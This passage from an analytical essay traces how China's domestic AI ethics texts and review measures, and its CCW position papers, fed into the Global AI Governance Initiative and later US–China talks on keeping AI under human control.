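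Ten bodies, led by the science ministry and including a committee of the Central Military Commission, then set out the review procedure in trial measures published on 8 October 2023, ten days before Xi announced the Initiative. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a review committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of those present. Reviewers must check that algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, which makes control in the engineering sense used in 2019 a condition of approval.

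It is less certain which institutions must have an ethics committee. In CSET's English translations, the 2022 Opinions require one at organisations that work on AI "or" do ethically sensitive research, while the 2023 measures require one at those that work on AI "and" do such research. The 2023 wording would exempt many ordinary AI companies.

### The AI review measures of 2026

China now has separate rules for AI. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them as trial measures dated 20 March 2026 and published them in early April. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration among the issuers, which no longer include the Central Military Commission.

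The person in charge of a project must seek ethics review for AI research, technological development and similar activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. That person applies to the institution's own committee or, if it has no suitable one, to an outside service centre. The application must describe the algorithms, data sources and intended users, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

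The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives one possible outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text has 修改后再审, "review again after modification", so an applicant who makes the changes still has to wait for approval. Approved projects face another review at least once a year as a rule, or every six months if they are on a high-risk list. Projects on that list also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint. It has three entries:

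- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that endanger safety or health

The measures combine the two later senses of control. Under Article 15, reviewers ask whether a system can cope with extreme situations and whether its users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. A careful committee could use this to demand proof that a system will stop when told to, though the measures don't require such a test. The measures don't include the rights to refuse an AI service or withdraw from it. The review committee can "suspend or terminate" (暂停或终止) the project.

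The lending assistant might be reviewed before anyone builds it, if the developer's committee sees a risk to dignity or public order. The reviewers would then look at bias in the training data and fair access to opportunities. They would also check users' control, and the "users" here are probably the loan officers. A bank that buys a finished model may not need a review, since the measures concentrate on research and development.

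The measures contain no scale of fines, and Article 32 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, among others. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison, because a committee inside the institution that wants to do the work usually makes the first decision. Article 9 requires the institution to fund that committee and protect its independence, but the members may still hesitate to block a valuable product.

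It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply these requirements. They began with a trial in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that the trial lasts six months from 1 June.

The influence of the Ethical Norms on these rules is mostly unacknowledged. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry traces its measures to the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 measures, and doesn't mention the Ethical Norms. Chongqing's science bureau did cite them, in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), as a basis for its guide to ethics review, although they are a non-binding national text. It also extended review to the management, development, supply and use of AI, the four activities the Ethical Norms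 cover.

Newer guidelines apply to AI agents and humanoid robots and stress human oversight. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as the first to cover AI's full life cycle. But the governance committee had already announced that aim in Article 1 of the Ethical Norms.

### The Cyberspace Administration's algorithm rules

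The Cyberspace Administration and three other regulators issued binding provisions on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, and they took effect two months later (China Law & Practice, *Provisions for the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, 2022). The provisions apply to companies that use algorithms to select or rank what people see online. They carry penalties, according to AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

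Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, sets out the main duties. A service must explain the basic logic of its recommendations and let users turn personalisation off. It may not use people's preferences and buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must file its algorithm with the authorities and undergo a security assessment.

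The off switch is the closest these rules come to the right of withdrawal in the Ethical Norms. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary, called it a global precedent. The governance committee probably had little influence on the switch, since the Cyberspace Administration had published its draft rules in August 2021, a month before the Ethical Norms. The switch is also much narrower than the right of withdrawal. The provisions let a user turn off a personalised video feed, but don't give a loan applicant the right to a human decision.

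| Document | In effect | Led by | Main requirement | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms | September 2021 | Governance committee | Follow the basic and specific norms | None of its own |
| Algorithm provisions | March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration | Inform users, offer an off switch, file certain algorithms | Yes |
| Opinions | March 2022 | Party and State Council general offices | Set up review committees | Loss of funds and honours; Party discipline |
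| Ethics review measures | December 2023 | Science ministry | Review risky research in advance | Under other laws |
| AI review measures | March 2026 | Industry ministry | Review risky AI projects in advance | Under other laws |

Sheehan expected the Cyberspace Administration to have more power than the science ministry, and he thought the industry ministry could gain influence as AI spread beyond the internet. The 2026 measures support both predictions. The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics, while the science ministry coordinates the ethics of science as a whole. Under Article 26, a project can skip the second review, by experts, if it already needs registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided that those procedures check for ethics. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The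 article could exempt many of the algorithms on the high-risk list that can sway public opinion from expert review, because companies already have to file them with the Cyberspace Administration.

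## From domestic norms to a diplomatic position

Less than three months after the governance committee issued the Ethical Norms, Chinese diplomats began using similar wording in Geneva. They submitted two papers to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, one on military AI in 2021 and one on AI ethics in 2022, and the Initiative draws on both.

### The military position paper

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the position paper on military AI on 13 December 2021. According to Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) covers eight subjects, from strategic security to international cooperation. It states that countries, "especially major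 countries", should develop military AI prudently and not seek absolute military advantage, and that their weapons should comply with international humanitarian law.

Several passages closely resemble the Ethical Norms. In the paper, humans are the "final subject of responsibility", a clumsier translation of the Norms' 最终责任主体. Weapon systems must be under human control, and countries must make efforts to "ensure human suspension at any time". The Norms' 2021 right to halt an AI system thus becomes a duty on states to try to ensure that humans can halt weapon systems. The paper also includes the principle of "AI for good", so China was using that slogan in Geneva eleven months before the ethics position paper.

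### The ethics position paper

Li also submitted the second paper, at the convention's annual meeting, according to Xinhua (2022). The paper mostly concerns civilian AI, an odd subject for a weapons treaty. It makes the connection by referring back to the military paper's request that countries observe national or regional ethical norms, then sets out what AI ethics should involve, based on China's "own policies and practices" and "useful international experience". The opening warns that misuse of AI may undermine human dignity and violate human rights, according to a summary in China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022), whose headline confuses the two papers.

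The recommendations, in AGORA's copy, have four parts, and nearly all are addressed to governments:

- **Regulation:** Governments should write ethics rules, set up ethics review and assess AI security. They should prepare for worst cases, build early-warning systems and manage AI by risk tier and category. Each country should do this in a way that suits its own stage of development and culture.
- **Research and development:** Governments should require developers to discipline themselves, improve their data and algorithms, and keep AI under human control. Developers should also avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences, a phrase from the military paper.
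- **Utilization:** Governments should prohibit unlawful and unethical uses, have products evaluated before use and see that operators receive training. People should be able to revoke permission to use their data.
- **International cooperation:** All countries should share AI's benefits and take part in making rules. Joint research should meet the ethics requirements of the countries where the partners are located.

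Much of this repeats the Ethical Norms but assigns the duties to governments. Under Article 13 of the Norms, developers should fully consider differing needs (充分考虑差异化诉求) and avoid possible bias in data and algorithms. In the position paper, governments "should require R&D entities" to do both. Article 20 prohibits the use of AI products that violate laws, ethics or standards, and in the position paper governments should prohibit such use. Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare emergency and compensation plans, but the position paper gives that task to governments.

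The change suits a meeting of states, which can't give orders to companies directly. But it also makes people more dependent on their governments. An applicant rejected by a biased lending model could at least point the developer to its duty under Article 13, even though the Norms are not binding. Under the position paper, the applicant's government would first have to impose that duty.

In one case, the new subject reverses the purpose of a clause. Article 7 of the Norms bans the improper use of power and calls for defining the duties and limits of power (职责和权力边界) of those who manage AI. The position paper instead calls on governments to clarify the "responsibilities and power boundaries of AI-related entities" and protect the legitimate rights of "all groups". The clause originally limited officials' power but now has officials set limits for others, and the position paper omits the ban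 on improper use of power. The Initiative uses the 2022 version of the clause.

### Matching clauses in the Initiative

The argument that the Initiative descends from these texts has two premises: the Initiative reuses whole clauses from them, and Chinese officials and experts have described the documents as connected.

China's submission to the 2023 consultations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, is a useful source for the Chinese wording of the ethics position paper. Its section on AI repeats most of the position paper almost word for word, in Chinese and English. The last two rows of the table use the submission's Chinese text.

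| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording in the Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Common well-being | Governance Principles: 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 (with increasing humanity's common well-being as the goal) | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 (identical) |
| Bias | Governance Principles: 消除偏见和歧视 (eliminate bias and discrimination) | 避免…产生…偏见和歧视 (avoid producing bias and discrimination) |
| Personal information | Governance Principles: 反对任何窃取、篡改、泄露 (oppose any theft, tampering or leaking) | 反对窃取、篡改、泄露 (the same without "any") |
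| Auditable and traceable systems | Governance Principles: 逐步实现可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy) | 打造可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖的人工智能技术 (build AI technology with these four qualities) |
| Human control | Ethical Norms: 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (ensure that AI is always under human control) | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (identical) |
| Ethics first | Ethics position paper: 坚持伦理先行 (put ethics first) | 坚持伦理先行 (identical) |
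| Exclusive groups | Ethics position paper: 构建排他性集团、恶意阻挠他国技术发展 (form exclusive groups and maliciously obstruct other countries' technological development) | 构建排他性集团，恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 (the same, with "AI" for "technological") |

In their clauses on bias, the 2019 Governance Principles and the Initiative's Chinese text both list data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product development and application, in that order. The Initiative replaces "eliminate" with "avoid", which is weaker because a developer can avoid creating new bias without removing what is already there. The committee had already made that change in Article 13 of the 2021 Ethical Norms, so the Initiative combines the 2019 list with the 2021 verb. The Initiative also lists ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender, whereas the committee's texts name no such characteristics.

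A reader comparing only the official English translations would probably miss some of the matches. The phrase 可审核、可监督、可追溯 is "verifiable, regulatable, traceable" in the Global Digital Compact submission but "reviewed, monitored, and traced" in the Foreign Ministry's English version of the Initiative.

The Initiative revises the most recent paper, but it evidently also draws on the committee's 2019 text or another document that copied it. The committee listed four such qualities in 2019 and six in 2021, and the Compact submission lists five, but the Initiative returns to the original four. Its clause on personal information is also closer to the 2019 version than to the shorter one in the ethics position paper.

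In the Ethical Norms, the clause "always under human control" follows from rights that people hold, but in the ethics position paper and the Initiative, the identical clause appears among the duties of developers.

The military position paper also contributed more than its subject would suggest. Its preamble calls for a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" vision of security at a time of challenges to world peace and development, as does the Initiative's. The Initiative repeats the paper's request that major countries treat military AI prudently and responsibly. None of the clauses in the table come from the Development Plan. Its clearest influence on the Initiative's wording is the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", to which the Initiative adds "fair" (公平性).

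### What officials and experts have said

Zeng Yi, a member of the governance committee, connected the ethics position paper to the committee's work a week after Li submitted it. He wrote that the paper "gets inspiration from" China's own experience, and named the Governance Principles, the Ethical Norms and the March 2022 Opinions as national guidelines. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in presenting his committee's work as influential. His article appeared eleven months before the Initiative, so it supports only the link between the domestic texts and the position paper.

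A speech by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, connects these texts to the Initiative. He gave it to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at a meeting that Zeng also briefed. In AGORA's copy of the speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) cited the Development Plan and both position papers. He put ethics first and called "people-oriented" and "AI for good" the basic principles for regulating AI. He also raised terrorists' misuse of AI and a stronger voice for developing countries, both of which are missing from the ethics position paper but appear in the Initiative three months later.

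The Initiative's preamble provides weaker evidence. In one sentence, China calls on countries to exchange information, prevent risks together and develop a governance framework based on broad consensus. The Chinese version of the sentence begins "we reaffirm" (我们重申), which presents the point as one China had made before, but the English has only "We call on". Xi had made the same appeal in nearly the same words at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, so "reaffirm" probably refers to that speech. The phrase about a framework with broad consensus goes back to the seventh Governance Principle, but the drafters may not have been thinking of it.

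Later official statements present the Initiative and the position papers as parts of one policy. Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, mentioned the Initiative and both position papers together on 30 November 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists official positions in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, where the ethics position paper is the earliest entry and the Initiative is the next. Neither source identifies the Initiative's drafters or the documents they used.

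### The objection from international principles

Arguably, everyone writes about AI this way. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that covered well-being, fairness, transparency and accountability. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them in June, days before the governance committee published its own. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* calls for AI systems to be auditable and traceable. China accepted that text in 2021, as *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the US research organisation CNA, noted at the time.

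Chinese sources also support the sceptic. Zeng said the position paper's values were consistent with UNESCO's. Huanqiu reported that when Li presented the military paper, he said it built on years of discussion under the weapons convention and on other countries' useful practices.

The objection is valid for single concepts. If the Initiative and the Governance Principles shared only words such as "fairness", "transparency" and "well-being", the resemblance would prove very little. The idea of human control was also common in debates about autonomous weapons well before 2021.

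Separate use of the UNESCO recommendation doesn't explain the longer matches. Two drafters drawing on it independently would be unlikely to list the same five stages at which bias can arise, in the same order. They would also be unlikely to both pair humanity's well-being as a "goal" with security and 人类权益 (human rights and interests) as a "premise", as the 2019 principles and the Initiative do. The match on "ethics first" extends to the rest of the sentence, which covers ethical principles, norms and accountability mechanisms.

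Stock phrases in Chinese official writing are a more serious problem for the argument. Theft, tampering and leaking appear together in China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, so those three terms alone aren't evidence of borrowing from the Governance Principles. Almost any Chinese diplomatic text may mention a "community with a shared future". But the full clause on personal information, which also covers "other illegal collection and use", has the same wording in the 2019 and 2023 texts, and that is harder to explain as habit.

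The longer matches make direct or indirect copying from Chinese texts very likely, but they don't show that the ideas began in China. The governance committee could have taken an idea from the OECD in 2019 and written it in Chinese, and the Initiative's drafters could then have copied that sentence.

### What the Initiative dropped

The Initiative omits the rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it and halt the system. The ethics position paper had already dropped all three in 2022. Halting had appeared in the military paper, and it returned in Zhang's speech, where he wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Initiative left it out again three months later.

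Article 16 of the Ethical Norms gave users the right to know that they are dealing with AI. The ethics position paper reduced this to the public's "rights of knowledge", and the Initiative has no equivalent. The Initiative also lacks the mechanism for revoking permission to use personal data, which both the Governance Principles and the ethics position paper included.

The Governance Principles called for research on the risks of more advanced AI in the same sentence as the aim that AI should always develop in a direction beneficial to humanity (始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展). The Initiative keeps the aim almost unchanged in its people-centered clause and drops the call for research. It supports technology for AI governance and the use of AI to prevent AI risks, but it doesn't single out more advanced systems. A document addressed to states might reasonably leave consumer rights to national law, but that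 reason doesn't apply to research on the risks of more advanced AI, which is an obvious subject for international cooperation.

### What it added

Most of the Initiative's additions concern relations between states. It says that a country supplying AI products to another should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The ethics position paper included a narrower version of this rule that covered joint research. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The military paper had already opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty, so the principle was already part of Chinese diplomacy, although it did not appear in the four main texts.

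The Initiative's support for open source is only partly new. As Zhang pointed out, the Development Plan made open source and openness a basic principle. But that plan was for China's own AI development, while the Initiative encourages countries to share open-source AI worldwide.

The Initiative's final addition is support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In 2017 the State Council had proposed founding international AI organisations, and the military paper called for a "universal international regime", but neither proposed a UN body for AI as a whole. The Initiative supports only discussion of such a body and does not specify its powers.

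The treatment of monopolies shows how the emphasis moved from companies to states. The Governance Principles call for avoiding monopolies over data and platforms (避免数据与平台垄断), and Article 14 of the Ethical Norms prohibits using such monopolies to disrupt competition. The obvious target would be a large internet company that shut its rivals out of a market. The Initiative has no such clause, but it opposes using technological monopolies (技术垄断) and "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers to development and disrupt the global AI supply chain.

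The two clauses share little beyond the word "monopoly" (垄断). The newer one is much closer to the Global Digital Compact submission, which opposes "technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures" and calls for open supply chains. The newer clause is probably a response to US policy. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in his July 2023 speech Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony through "exclusive small clubs". The domestic rules on platforms still apply in China, but the Initiative contains no call for other governments to adopt similar rules.

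### Later diplomatic use

China again applied the Initiative's wording to weapons in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs submission to the UN on military AI. The submission cites the 2021 military paper and the Initiative, and defines the two slogans more precisely than the earlier texts did. A "people-centered approach" to military AI means that humans bear final responsibility, control the weapon systems, and respect human dignity and human rights. "AI for good" means using military AI to help maintain peace, complying with international humanitarian law, and trying to reduce collateral casualties. The submission does not repeat the 2021 commitment to try to ensure that humans can suspend a weapon at any time.

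In November 2025, the Chinese government (2025) cited both position papers in a working paper for the weapons convention. The same month, it sent the full Initiative to a UN commission as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

The phrase "always under human control" later became the most prominent. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, attributed it to Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Xi then took the message to the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *'Always under human control'* that China's account of those talks included a proposal for the two countries to continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse.

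Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The Chinese phrase covers all AI but doesn't specify who exercises control or how, while Bessent's version requires a person to take part in each decision but covers only military ones.
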